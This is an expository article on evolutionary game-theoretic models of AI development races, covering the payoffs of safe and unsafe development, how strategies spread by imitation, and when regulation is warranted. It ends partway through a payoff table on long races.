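# Evolutionary game-theoretic models of safe and unsafe AI development races

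## The race game and how strategies spread in a population

Evolutionary game-theoretic models of AI races describe developers, which may be companies or states, that compete to be first to dominate a field through AI and can move faster by skipping safety work. The field may be as narrow as self-driving cars or as broad as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything humans do. The first developer to reach a dominant position, which modellers call domain supremacy, wins a large prize. Until then, each developer repeatedly chooses between two actions, SAFE and UNSAFE. A developer that plays SAFE follows the precautions, pays for them and moves at normal speed, while one that plays UNSAFE skips them and moves faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

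Evolutionary game theory goes back to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used games to study contests between animals. Its central idea is that strategies that do well become more common, through reproduction in biology and through copying among people and firms. In a race, the theory predicts which behaviour will spread for a given speed gain and a given chance of disaster. That behaviour often differs from the one that would leave the developers best off as a group.

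The modellers turned to theory because they had little data. Deciding whether a race needs regulating requires estimates of how much risk corner-cutters run and how much they gain, and Han (2023) notes in *Evolutionary game theory* that such figures are usually missing early in a technology's life. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, cite the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people can hardly foresee a technology's effects until it is well developed and widely used. Without these figures, a model can still show what must be true for racing to be advantageous. Belief in a race can also help bring one about. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes governments that invest in AI for fear of missing out, which feeds a racing narrative and makes everyone more anxious.

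The research programme began with a position paper, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019). In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had published a game-theoretic model in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected that this model left out how teams adapt their strategies over time and how rewards or penalties might change their behaviour. They proposed to build a basic race model first and then add incentives, some applied by rival teams and some by institutions. They presented the plan in Honolulu in January 2019. Teesside University's catalogue entry for the paper links it to a grant, which ran until July 2021, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

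*To regulate or not*, which added Francisco Santos as an author, then presented the full model and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. Later papers added sanctions, voluntary commitments, and networks of unequal developers. The programme has since turned to experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one in which people played the race online for money, in sessions between June 2024 and July 2025.

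### The game

The basic race has two developers and seven parameters. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts most often used the values on the right.

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Speed advantage: speed of UNSAFE work, with SAFE speed set to 1 | 1.5 |
| p_r | Disaster probability: chance that a developer who always plays UNSAFE loses its gains | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| b | Round benefit: market income that the two developers share in each round | 4 |
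| c | Safety cost: price of playing SAFE for one round | 1 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| W | Race length: average number of rounds that a SAFE developer needs | 100 for a short race, 1,000,000 for a long one |
| p_fo | Detection probability: chance per round that UNSAFE work comes to light and earns nothing in that round | anywhere from 0 to 1 |

Each round is one step of development and yields an intermediate product that brings in some income, b. The developers split b in proportion to their speed. If a developer plays UNSAFE and is caught, its product earns nothing that round, and a rival who is not caught earns all of b. Each entry in the table below is the average payoff of the developer whose action is on the left.

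| Own action | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, two SAFE developers get 2 each and keep 1 after the safety cost of 1. When a SAFE developer meets an UNSAFE one, their speeds are 1 and 1.5, so the SAFE developer gets 40 per cent of the market, worth 1.6, and the UNSAFE one gets 60 per cent, worth 2.4. The SAFE developer keeps 0.6 after the safety cost. Two UNSAFE developers get 2 each and have no safety cost.

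| Own action | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2 |

Fernández Domingos and Han showed their participants these four payoffs. UNSAFE strictly dominates SAFE, meaning that it has the higher payoff whatever the rival does: 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival plays SAFE, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival plays UNSAFE. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study in which language models play the same game, describes a tension between the single round, which always favours UNSAFE, and the race as a whole, which alone carries the risk of a setback.

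Detection can stop UNSAFE from being the dominant strategy. At p_fo = 0.5, a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one earns 1.8 on average, because half the time it has the market to itself. An UNSAFE developer earns 1.2 against a SAFE rival and 1.5 against another UNSAFE one. Each developer therefore does better by choosing the opposite action to its rival's.

Three ideas from ordinary game theory help in reading such tables. The first is the Nash equilibrium, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines as a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the table without detection, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose UNSAFE. An equilibrium can be bad for the players, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) uses a version where mutual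 cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so both players defect and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

In a coordination game, by contrast, each player does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria. One example is the stag hunt, which reorders the same four numbers so that mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and a lone defector gets 3. Whether a group ends up in mutual cooperation or mutual defection depends on what its members expect of one another, or on where they started.

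A single round of the race is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination game. UNSAFE dominates SAFE, as defection dominates cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but two UNSAFE developers earn 2 each and two SAFE developers earn only 1 each, so both do better when both play UNSAFE. However, UNSAFE play also risks a disaster at the end of the race, in which a developer loses both its round income and its prize. The probability of this loss is p_r for a developer who always played UNSAFE, half that for one who did so half the time, and zero for one who never did. Depending on p_r, this risk can make the race as a whole a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

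The basic model is deliberately designed so that the loss falls on the developer who caused it. In models of climate change, everyone suffers if the group fails, but Han and colleagues argue in their agenda that in an AI race the team that ignores safety bears more of the danger itself. Anyone who thinks unsafe AI mainly endangers bystanders will find this the model's most contestable assumption.

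Race length matters because it changes how much the prize is worth per round. After each round, another is needed with probability ω, so a race lasts W = 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, or 100 rounds when ω = 0.99. A developer who always plays UNSAFE needs only W/s rounds, about 67 in this case. If B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the market income of 4. If W = 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and payoffs depend almost entirely on the four numbers in the small table.

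Each developer follows one of three fixed rules. An Always Safe developer plays SAFE in every round, and an Always Unsafe developer always plays UNSAFE. A Conditionally Safe developer plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. This rule is tit-for-tat, which is famous for sustaining cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Han and colleagues include it because a careful company might well start cutting corners once it sees a rival pull ahead.

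The Conditionally Safe strategy has a weakness in a race that it lacks in an ordinary repeated game. Against an Always Unsafe rival, the Conditionally Safe developer falls half a step behind in the first round (at s = 1.5), matches the rival's speed from then on, and so finishes second. The payoff formulas apply the disaster probability to the Always Unsafe winner but not to the Conditionally Safe developer, even though it played UNSAFE in every round after the first.

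### From payoffs to a population

Classical game theory analyzes what a perfectly rational developer would do. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that this requires developer A to think about developer B, who is thinking about A, and so on without end. In evolutionary models, players only need to notice who is doing well and copy them.

The procedure starts with a population of Z developers, usually 100, each with one strategy and each equally likely to race against any other. A developer's success is its average payoff over these races. If k developers use strategy A and the rest use B, an A player meets k − 1 others of its own kind and Z − k of the other kind, so its average is

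P_A = [(k − 1) × π_AA + (Z − k) × π_AB] / (Z − 1)

where π_AB means the payoff of A against B. The formula for B has the same form.

If the race were a single round without prize, disaster or detection, and 30 developers played UNSAFE and 70 played SAFE, the UNSAFE developers' average payoff would be (29 × 2 + 70 × 2.4)/99, or 2.28. The SAFE developers' average would be (30 × 0.6 + 69 × 1)/99, or 0.88. The difference is 1.40, and in this game it stays the same however many developers play each strategy.

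Next comes imitation. Two developers are drawn at random; the first looks at the second and copies its strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × payoff difference))

where the payoff difference is the second developer's payoff minus the first's. Traulsen and colleagues took this formula from statistical physics. The number β is the selection strength. At β = 0 the probability is always one half, so copying is random. When β is very large, developers practically always copy the more successful and never the less successful. At β = 0.1, the value in most of the 2020 results, a payoff difference of 1.40 gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.14)) = 0.535. A SAFE developer who looks at an UNSAFE one switches with probability 53.5 per cent, and an UNSAFE developer who looks at a SAFE one switches with probability 46.5 per cent. That is a slight push. In a short race payoffs can differ by 50 or more because of the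 prize, and then the same β gives 99.3 per cent.

Copying alone eventually leaves everyone using the same strategy, because nobody can copy a strategy that has died out. The models therefore add mutation, in which a developer occasionally tries a strategy at random. This can be interpreted as experimentation or error. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts assume that mutation is so rare that the population settles on one strategy before the next mutant appears, so at most two strategies are present at any time. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) uses the same simplification, relying on a theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof. The theorem shows that when mutation is very rare, it is enough to track the population's changes from one shared strategy to another.

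The shortcut counts only uniform populations, so it misses cases where two strategies coexist for a long time. This can happen when each strategy is the better reply to the other, as in the example with p_fo = 0.5. Traulsen and Hauert show that in such games the time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with population size.

The size of each jump depends on the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy ends up taking over the whole population. Write r_j for the chance of losing an A player divided by the chance of gaining one, when there are j of them. Under the imitation formula r_j equals e^(−β × (P_A − P_B)), and the fixation probability of A is

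ρ = 1/(1 + r_1 + r_1 × r_2 + … + r_1 × r_2 × … × r_(Z−1))

In the single-round example, every r_j for an UNSAFE newcomer is e^(−0.14), or 0.869, and the sum reduces to (1 − 0.869)/(1 − 0.869^100), so one UNSAFE developer has about a 0.13 chance of converting 99 SAFE ones. A lone SAFE developer converts 99 UNSAFE ones about once in eight million attempts. Under random copying, the chance would be 1 in 100 in both directions. The bias toward UNSAFE is only three and a half percentage points per comparison, but it compounds over a hundred developers, so when one strategy does take over from a single developer, it is almost always UNSAFE.

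The fixation probabilities determine the stationary distribution, which *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) defines as the proportion of time the population spends in each uniform state in the long run. With two strategies, the share of time in the all-UNSAFE state is the fixation probability of UNSAFE divided by the sum of the two fixation probabilities. In the example, this share is more than 99.999 per cent. If β is lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, the fixation probabilities become 1.8 per cent for UNSAFE and 0.46 per cent for the other strategy, and the share falls to 80 per cent. With three strategies, each newcomer is equally likely to bring either of the two absent strategies, and the modeller solves for the shares that one more step would leave unchanged. In this literature's graphs, the "frequency" of Always Unsafe is usually this share of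 time.

There is a quicker test for the direction of change. Strategy A risk-dominates B if a lone A player is likelier to take over a population of B than the reverse, and in a large population this holds when

π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB

Half of each side is a strategy's payoff in a population split evenly between A and B, so the test shows which strategy earns more in that population. Traulsen and Hauert show that under this imitation rule the test works for any selection strength, which is why the main boundaries in the race models do not depend on β. In the single-round game, the sum is 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 for UNSAFE and 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for SAFE.

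The risk-dominance test can select the worse of two equilibria because it gives the payoff from cooperating alone the same weight as the payoff from cooperating together. In the stag hunt above, cooperation and defection tie, at 4 + 1 and 3 + 2. If the lone cooperator's payoff falls from 1 to 0, defection wins, although two cooperators still earn twice as much as two defectors. A SAFE developer with an UNSAFE rival is in the lone cooperator's position, since it pays for safety and loses the prize. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts divide short races into compliance, dilemma and innovation zones by comparing what is best for the group with what risk-dominates.

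### What the population stands for

Han describes the population as 100 development teams, which may be companies or nations. A laboratory might imitate a rival by shortening its testing after the rival did so and released its product first, or by hiring the rival's managers, who bring their habits with them. Investors may also press a slow company to work like a fast one. None of this requires anyone to calculate an equilibrium, and in that respect copying is a more believable account of how firms behave than perfect foresight.

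Imitation requires firms to see what they are copying, and while a competitor's launch date is public, the tests it skipped may not be. In the model, developers revise their strategies only after comparing their average payoffs over whole races, including prizes and disasters. This suits a world with many races in many fields, where developers can learn from the winners and losers of earlier races. The model is a poor fit for a single race to general AI, which would produce no result to imitate until it was over.

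The results also depend on the number of developers. Han and colleagues expected that a race might come down to a few teams or even two. Two are enough to play the game, but the theory of how strategies spread assumes a larger population. With five developers instead of 100, and everything else in the single-round example unchanged at β = 0.1, the population spends only about 65 per cent of its time in the all-UNSAFE state, because a few chance imitations are enough to move it out of that state. A large prize can offset the effect of a small population, since copying the more successful strategy is close to certain even among five developers when payoffs differ by 50. In long races, where a round is worth 1 or 2 and the prize hardly counts, the results depend much more on the assumption of 100 developers.

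## Short races: when unsafe development wins and when that does harm

In a short race, the prize is worth far more per round than the market income, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the speed advantage s and the disaster probability p_r. UNSAFE work spreads for a wide range of values of both. It makes the developers as a group better off in part of that range and worse off in the rest. The model therefore has two thresholds, one for whether UNSAFE work is best for the group and one for whether it spreads.

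### Payoffs for a whole race

To compare strategies, Han and colleagues add the prize to the round income and average the total over the number of rounds in the race. Two Always Safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each gets B/(2W) per round from it. Two Always Unsafe developers also split the prize, but they finish in W/s rounds, so each gets sB/(2W) per round. If an Always Unsafe developer races an Always Safe one, it takes the whole prize after W/s rounds, which is worth sB/W per round. The safe developer gets only its round income, as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains in a later use of the same table. The modellers then multiply everything an Always Unsafe developer earns by 1 − p_r, its chance of avoiding disaster.

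In the table below, π_SU is a developer's payoff from a single round in which it acts safely and its rival acts unsafely, and the other pairs of letters follow the same order. With no detection, the typical values are π_SS = 1, π_SU = 0.6, π_US = 2.4 and π_UU = 2.

| Own strategy | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + π_UU) |

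In this example, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. The prize is worth 100 per round to a developer who wins it alone in 100 rounds, and 150 per round to one who wins it alone in 67. The next table gives the payoffs per round at two levels of risk, including those for Conditionally Safe.

| Developer and rival | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against Always Safe | 51 | 51 |
| Always Safe against Always Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
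| Always Unsafe against Always Safe | 60.96 | 15.24 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Unsafe | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Always Unsafe against Conditionally Safe | 60.80 | 15.20 |

At p_r = 0.6, an Always Unsafe developer loses everything in six races out of ten, but still earns more on average than a safe one would. It earns 60.96 rather than 51 against a safe rival, and 30.8 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. If both developers therefore choose Always Unsafe, each earns 30.8, when each would have earned 51 if both had been safe. A single unsafe developer reduces the pair's combined earnings from 102 to 61.56, about as low as the 61.6 they earn when both are unsafe.

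At p_r = 0.9, the unsafe developer still finishes first every time it meets a safe one, but it keeps its winnings in only one race out of ten. Its average payoff is therefore 15.24, far below the 51 it would have earned by playing SAFE. Developers in this model copy strategies with higher average payoffs, and those averages include the races that end in disaster, so finishing first is not enough to make a strategy worth copying.

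### The two thresholds

Mutual safety is better for the group when two Always Safe developers earn more than two Always Unsafe ones:

B/(2W) + π_SS > (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + π_UU)

In a short race the round payoffs are tiny beside the prize. Without them, B/(2W) cancels on both sides and leaves 1 > s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Unsafe developers finish s times as fast, but only a fraction 1 − p_r of their races end well. The group gains from unsafe development only if the extra speed more than makes up for the lost races. At s = 1.5, p_r must be below 0.333 for this to happen, or below 0.338 when the round payoffs are included.

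For selection, Han and colleagues use risk dominance, which asks which strategy earns more in a population split evenly between the two. Always Safe passes this test against Always Unsafe when

B/(2W) + π_SS + π_SU > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + π_US + sB/(2W) + π_UU)

Without the round payoffs, this becomes 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. In an evenly split population, a safe developer gets half a prize when it meets another safe one and nothing when it meets an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets half a prize when it meets another unsafe one and a whole prize when it meets a safe one, so its total is three times as large. It also collects prizes s times as fast. At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.778, or 0.775 with the round payoffs included.

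These formulas contain neither the safety cost nor the detection probability. In the example, raising the detection probability from 0 to 0.5 moves each threshold by less than 0.01, because a developer who is caught loses only that round's market income. Removing the safety cost (c = 0) has a similarly small effect, lowering the selection threshold from 0.775 to 0.766. The formulas also remain fairly accurate for longer races. At W = 1,000, where the prize is worth 10 per round, the exact thresholds are 0.37 and 0.75.

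The thresholds are 0.67 and 0.89 if UNSAFE work is three times as fast as SAFE work, and 0.09 and 0.70 if it is only 10 per cent faster. Almost any speed advantage therefore lets UNSAFE spread at disaster probabilities up to two thirds, because a developer who finishes slightly ahead takes the entire prize.

The selection threshold depends on this winner-takes-all rule. If the developers instead split the prize at the end of the race in proportion to their speed, as they split the market, an unsafe developer racing a safe one would get 60 per cent of it at s = 1.5. The selection threshold would then fall to 1 − 1/s, the same as the threshold for the group, although the two strategies would coexist at some levels of risk. This result is derived here from the model, and Han and colleagues do not report it. It suggests that the conflict between the strategy that spreads and the one that is best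 for the group is likely to be worst in fields where coming second is worth nothing.

### Three zones and what they imply for regulation

The two thresholds divide short races into three zones. The boundaries below are for s = 1.5.

| Zone | Disaster probability | Better for the group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 0.33 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | SAFE | UNSAFE |
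| Compliance | above 0.78 | SAFE | SAFE |

Han and colleagues conclude that only the dilemma zone calls for regulation of unsafe work. In the compliance zone, developers already learn to play SAFE, so rules would change nothing. In the innovation zone, rules would push developers toward behaviour that earns them less. Han and colleagues still see a use for encouraging safety in the compliance zone and risk-taking in the innovation zone when developers are experimenting and do not yet reliably copy the most successful behaviour.

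The harm varies widely within the dilemma zone. Near the lower boundary, two unsafe developers earn almost as much as two safe ones, so a regulator could recover little. Near the upper boundary, they earn only about a third as much, about 17 rather than 51 in the example. Just beyond that boundary, SAFE takes over and average earnings triple. In the model, regulation is therefore most needed when the danger is high but not quite high enough to deter unsafe development by itself.

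The modellers have given general readers simpler advice. In The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, they call short races "AI sprints", report that competitors who always overlooked safety won every time, and say that regulating these races would make sense. They leave out the innovation zone, where the 2020 paper warns against regulation. Han, Santos and colleagues are closer to that paper in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*. They also say that short races should be regulated, but add that the exact rules depend on a balance between innovation speed and risk, and that explicit regulation becomes crucial only when individual benefits conflict with society's interest.

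A regulator would also have to work out which zone a race is in with little data on risk or speed. The estimates need not be very precise, since at s = 1.5 the dilemma zone covers almost half of all possible disaster probabilities. But an error near a boundary can reverse the advice. A regulator who knows that p_r is about 0.4 should restrain unsafe work if s is 1.5 but leave it alone if s is 2.

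"Better for the group" here means only a higher average payoff for developers, which is how Han and colleagues measure social welfare. Users and bystanders have no payoffs in the model. In the innovation zone, UNSAFE is better for developers, but whether it is better for anyone else depends on harms that this version of the model leaves out.

### The simulations, and why Conditionally Safe does not help

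Han and colleagues checked the thresholds by computing the stationary distribution for a population of 100 developers with all three strategies and β = 0.1. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, Always Unsafe dominated at p_r = 0.6, while Always Safe and Conditionally Safe dominated at p_r = 0.9. When they varied s and p_r together, the region where Always Unsafe was common ended near the line p_r = 1 − 1/(3s). The pattern was similar at β = 0.01 and β = 0.001.

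The result is so lopsided because, at p_r = 0.6, a single Always Unsafe developer has about a 65 per cent chance of taking over a population of 99 Always Safe ones (its fixation probability), while a single Always Safe developer has practically no chance of doing the reverse. The unsafe developer's chance was 13 per cent in the single-round game, which had no prize to widen the payoff differences.

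Conditionally Safe does little to change this. Tit-for-tat works in repeated prisoner's dilemmas because a player who defects gains a little once and then loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round, which outweighs the gain if the game lasts long enough. In the race, most of the reward goes to whoever is ahead at the end, and retaliation never recovers the half step lost in the first round. It only reduces the Always Unsafe developer's market income, lowering that developer's payoff at p_r = 0.6 from 60.96 to 60.80.

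The conditional developer gains from retaliating. It earns 1.98 per round against an unsafe rival, compared with 0.6 for Always Safe, because it stops paying for safety and keeps an equal share of the market. That gain is small in a race where 51 was available. The selection threshold against Always Unsafe is 0.769 for Conditionally Safe and 0.775 for Always Safe, and in the short-race formula the two thresholds are identical. Han and colleagues therefore found much the same boundaries with and without the conditional strategy. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), their follow-up on sanctions and rewards, derives the same three regions from Always Safe and Always Unsafe alone.

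### Two different games in the dilemma zone

Risk dominance gives the direction of long-run change, but determining whether an already safe population would stay safe requires the Nash equilibria. They follow from the same payoff table, though the zones do not distinguish between these equilibria.

All-safe is an equilibrium if a developer facing a safe rival does no better by switching to UNSAFE. Leaving out the round payoffs, this requires B/(2W) ≥ (1 − p_r) × sB/W, or

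p_r ≥ 1 − 1/(2s)

At s = 1.5 this is 0.667, and the exact value in the example is 0.665. Both values lie inside the dilemma zone, so the zone contains two different games.

Below this value, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At p_r = 0.6, a lone unsafe developer gets 60.96, two safe developers get 51 each, two unsafe developers get 30.8 each, and a lone safe developer gets 0.6. UNSAFE is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Even if every other developer kept a promise to play SAFE, the last one would still gain by playing UNSAFE, so trust is not enough and something has to change the payoffs.

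Above 1 − 1/(2s), the race is a coordination game. At p_r = 0.7, an unsafe developer earns 45.72 against a safe rival, less than the 51 it would get by playing SAFE. Against an unsafe rival it earns 23.1, far more than 0.6. Safety survives if enough developers are already safe. Write q for s(1 − p_r), the speed advantage multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. In a large population, the share of safe developers at which both strategies earn the same is then

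q/(1 − q)

With the round payoffs included and p_r = 0.7, SAFE earns more than UNSAFE and spreads further only if more than 81 per cent of developers are safe. Below that threshold, UNSAFE earns more and spreads. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more when half of developers use it, so the threshold falls to 50 per cent at the boundary of the compliance zone. At p_r = 0.9 it is 17 per cent.

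All-unsafe remains an equilibrium even in the compliance zone. At p_r = 0.9, a developer surrounded by unsafe rivals earns 7.7 by developing unsafely and 0.6 by playing SAFE, because a SAFE developer would pay for safety and never win. In the example, all-unsafe stops being an equilibrium only when p_r exceeds 0.992. The full results at s = 1.5 are as follows.

| Disaster probability | Zone | Equilibria | Type of game |
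|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.34 | Innovation | all-unsafe | UNSAFE dominates and is better for both |
| 0.34 to 0.67 | Dilemma | all-unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Dilemma | all-safe and all-unsafe | Coordination, UNSAFE spreads in the long run |
| 0.78 to 0.99 | Compliance | all-safe and all-unsafe | Coordination, SAFE spreads in the long run |
| above 0.99 | Compliance | all-safe | SAFE dominates |

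When there are two equilibria, a population can take a very long time to leave the one it starts in. At p_r = 0.7, with 100 developers and β = 0.1, a lone Always Unsafe developer takes over an Always Safe population only about once in 1,100 attempts. The stationary distribution still puts nearly all of the time in the all-unsafe state, because the reverse takeover is even less likely, but an industry that began with a safe norm could keep it for a long time. At p_r = 0.9, an all-unsafe population will eventually become safe, but a lone Always Safe developer takes it over only about once in 6,600 attempts. Conditionally Safe does make a difference here, since it succeeds about once in 900 attempts.

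This weakens the advice to leave the compliance zone alone. That advice is sound if the industry is already safe or has time for thousands of experiments. But if most developers are cutting corners when the danger becomes clear, they may continue even though they would all prefer that everyone be safe. Rules or an agreement would then help, and would be easier to sustain than in the prisoner's dilemma because once enough developers had complied, none would want to leave.

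The safe equilibrium also depends on the model allowing only a few strategies. Suppose a developer racing an Always Safe rival plays UNSAFE once in 100 rounds. It finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, and its risk of disaster is only a hundredth of p_r. Even at p_r = 0.9, it earns about 100 per round, almost twice as much as by always playing safe. Fernández Domingos and Han found the same weakness in the version of the race used in their experiment. A strategy that opened with UNSAFE and then copied its rival beat Always Safe with almost no risk, so Always Safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they studied. A Conditionally Safe rival is harder to exploit because it answers a single UNSAFE move with one of its own and catches up a round later.

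### Does finishing sooner count as a gain?

All the results so far use payoffs averaged per round. A pair of unsafe developers wins the same prize as a safe pair, but in 67 rounds rather than 100, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much per round. The innovation zone depends entirely on this averaging.

The alternative is to add up what each developer earns over the whole race. Han and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it can be derived from the model's formulas. Two safe developers each earn half the prize plus 1 per round for 100 rounds, or 5,100. Two unsafe developers each earn half the prize plus 2 per round for about 67 rounds, or 5,133, which they keep with probability 1 − p_r. Mutual safety is therefore better when p_r exceeds 0.0065. If the prize is so large that per-round earnings are negligible, the comparison is between B/2 and (1 − p_r) × B/2, so mutual safety is better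 at every positive p_r and the innovation zone disappears.

At p_r = 0.2, in the middle of that zone, two unsafe developers each earn more per round than two safe ones, averaging 61.6 compared with 51, but less over the whole race, with expected totals of 4,107 and 5,100. The unsafe pair finishes 33 rounds earlier and earns about a fifth less.

The selection threshold changes much less. In total payoffs, risk dominance compares half a prize for safe developers with one and a half prizes, multiplied by 1 − p_r, for unsafe ones. SAFE therefore spreads when

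p_r > 2/3

whatever the value of s, as long as UNSAFE work is faster at all. The division between the two games in the dilemma zone moves to p_r = 1/2. At s = 1.5, the dilemma zone shifts from between 0.33 and 0.78 to between 0 and 0.67.

The game that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed is close to this version. Their race lasts nine rounds on average regardless of the players' speed, which only decides who wins the prize of 100. They find that mutual safety gives a higher total payoff than mutual unsafe play once the maximum risk exceeds 0.132. Comparing only the two unconditional strategies, they find that all-safe is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least 0.515, and all-unsafe is an equilibrium when it is at most 0.921. Their payoffs imply a risk-dominance threshold of 0.66. A narrow innovation zone remains below 0.132 because the prize is worth only about 11 per round, so market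 income still matters.

There are good reasons to count time. A company that finishes one product early can start on the next, so if it runs one race after another, the relevant measure is its earnings per year. Biologists often measure an animal's success per unit of time for the same reason. Money is also worth more now than later. If a round is a month, valuing a prize 1.5 times as highly because it arrives 33 months sooner implies a discount rate of about 16 per cent a year, which is not absurd for a risky business. Customers may also gain from earlier arrival, for instance when the product is medical.

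The case is weaker when there is no comparable race to enter afterward. A developer that reached general AI in 67 months rather than 100 could not use the time saved to win it again. Total payoffs seem the better measure for such a prize, and by that measure almost no level of risk is worth taking for speed alone.

Investors may reward companies for quick returns, so that imitation follows payoffs per round, while a government cares about the total payoff. The selection threshold would then stay at 1 − 1/(3s) and the threshold for the group would fall to zero, so at s = 1.5 every disaster probability up to 0.78 would lie in the dilemma zone. Unsafe work spreads over a wide range of risks under either measure, but the warning that regulating low-risk races would do harm holds only if the group's payoff is measured per round.

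### Other sources of speed, and safe work that fails

In the model, the only way to go faster is to skip precautions. Han and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that complying with safety requirements or obtaining ethical approval takes time and effort. That is reasonable, but companies also gain speed from better researchers, more computing power and new ideas. If both developers have these advantages equally, the race gets shorter and the thresholds don't change. If only one has them, it may be able to win while developing safely, but studying that case requires a model with unequal developers.

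Shortcuts may also save less time than they seem to, because faults that a developer did not test for can surface later and take time to repair. If repairs use up half of the 33 rounds saved in the example, the race takes 83 rounds and the true speed advantage is 1.2. The threshold for the group then falls from 0.33 to 0.17, while the selection threshold falls only from 0.78 to 0.72. The dilemma zone widens because unsafe work is now worth less to the group but still wins the race. Han and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of the model, which is that detected unsafe behaviour may build up and lengthen the race. They add that public trust in AI may also affect the race's length. They leave both effects to future work and present the model as a baseline.

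The other strong assumption is that a developer who always plays SAFE never suffers a disaster. Real precautions can fail. Suppose that safe developers have their own disaster probability, d. Their payoffs shrink by the factor 1 − d, and the thresholds become 1 − (1 − d)/s for the group and 1 − (1 − d)/(3s) for selection. With d = 0.1 and s = 1.5, the group threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and the selection threshold from 0.78 to 0.80. A race with p_r = 0.35 therefore moves from the dilemma zone into the innovation zone, because there is less reason to wait for precautions that are less effective.

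## Long races: detection and the cost of too much caution

In a long race (here, B = 10,000 and W = 1,000,000), the prize is too remote to affect anyone's choices much. Finishing second therefore reduces a developer's payoff very little, which helps the Conditionally Safe strategy most. Caution can spread even where the developers would earn more by taking risks, which is the reverse of the dilemma in short races.

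### The long-race thresholds

Without the prize, only the four single-round payoffs and the disaster probability matter. Two Always Safe developers each earn π_SS per round, and two Always Unsafe ones each earn (1 − p_r) × π_UU. Mutual safety is better for the group when

p_r > 1 − π_SS/π_UU

With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The speed advantage s doesn't affect the threshold, because two equally fast developers split the same market income however fast they are. Without detection, the threshold is 2c/b, the safety cost as a share of each developer's half of the market.

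Always Safe risk-dominates Always Unsafe when

π_SS + π_SU > (1 − p_r) × (π_US + π_UU)

In the example this means 1.6 > (1 − p_r) × 4.4, so the threshold is about 0.64. Speed still matters here because a faster developer takes market share from a safe rival, and at s = 3 the threshold rises to 0.80.

Against an Always Unsafe rival, the race lasts about 667,000 rounds, and a Conditionally Safe developer loses ground only in the first of them. After that both play UNSAFE and split the market, so the conditional developer earns π_UU. Because it finishes second, the payoff formulas spare it the risk of disaster. Conditionally Safe therefore risk-dominates Always Unsafe when π_SS + π_UU > (1 − p_r) × 2π_UU, or

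p_r > (1 − π_SS/π_UU)/2

This is exactly half the threshold for the group, or 0.25 in the example.

### The reversed dilemma

When p_r is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers would earn more if they all played UNSAFE, yet Conditionally Safe has the advantage over Always Unsafe. The payoffs per round at p_r = 0.4, excluding the prize, show how this happens.

| Own strategy | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe | Rival is Conditionally Safe |
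|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Always Unsafe | 1.44 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
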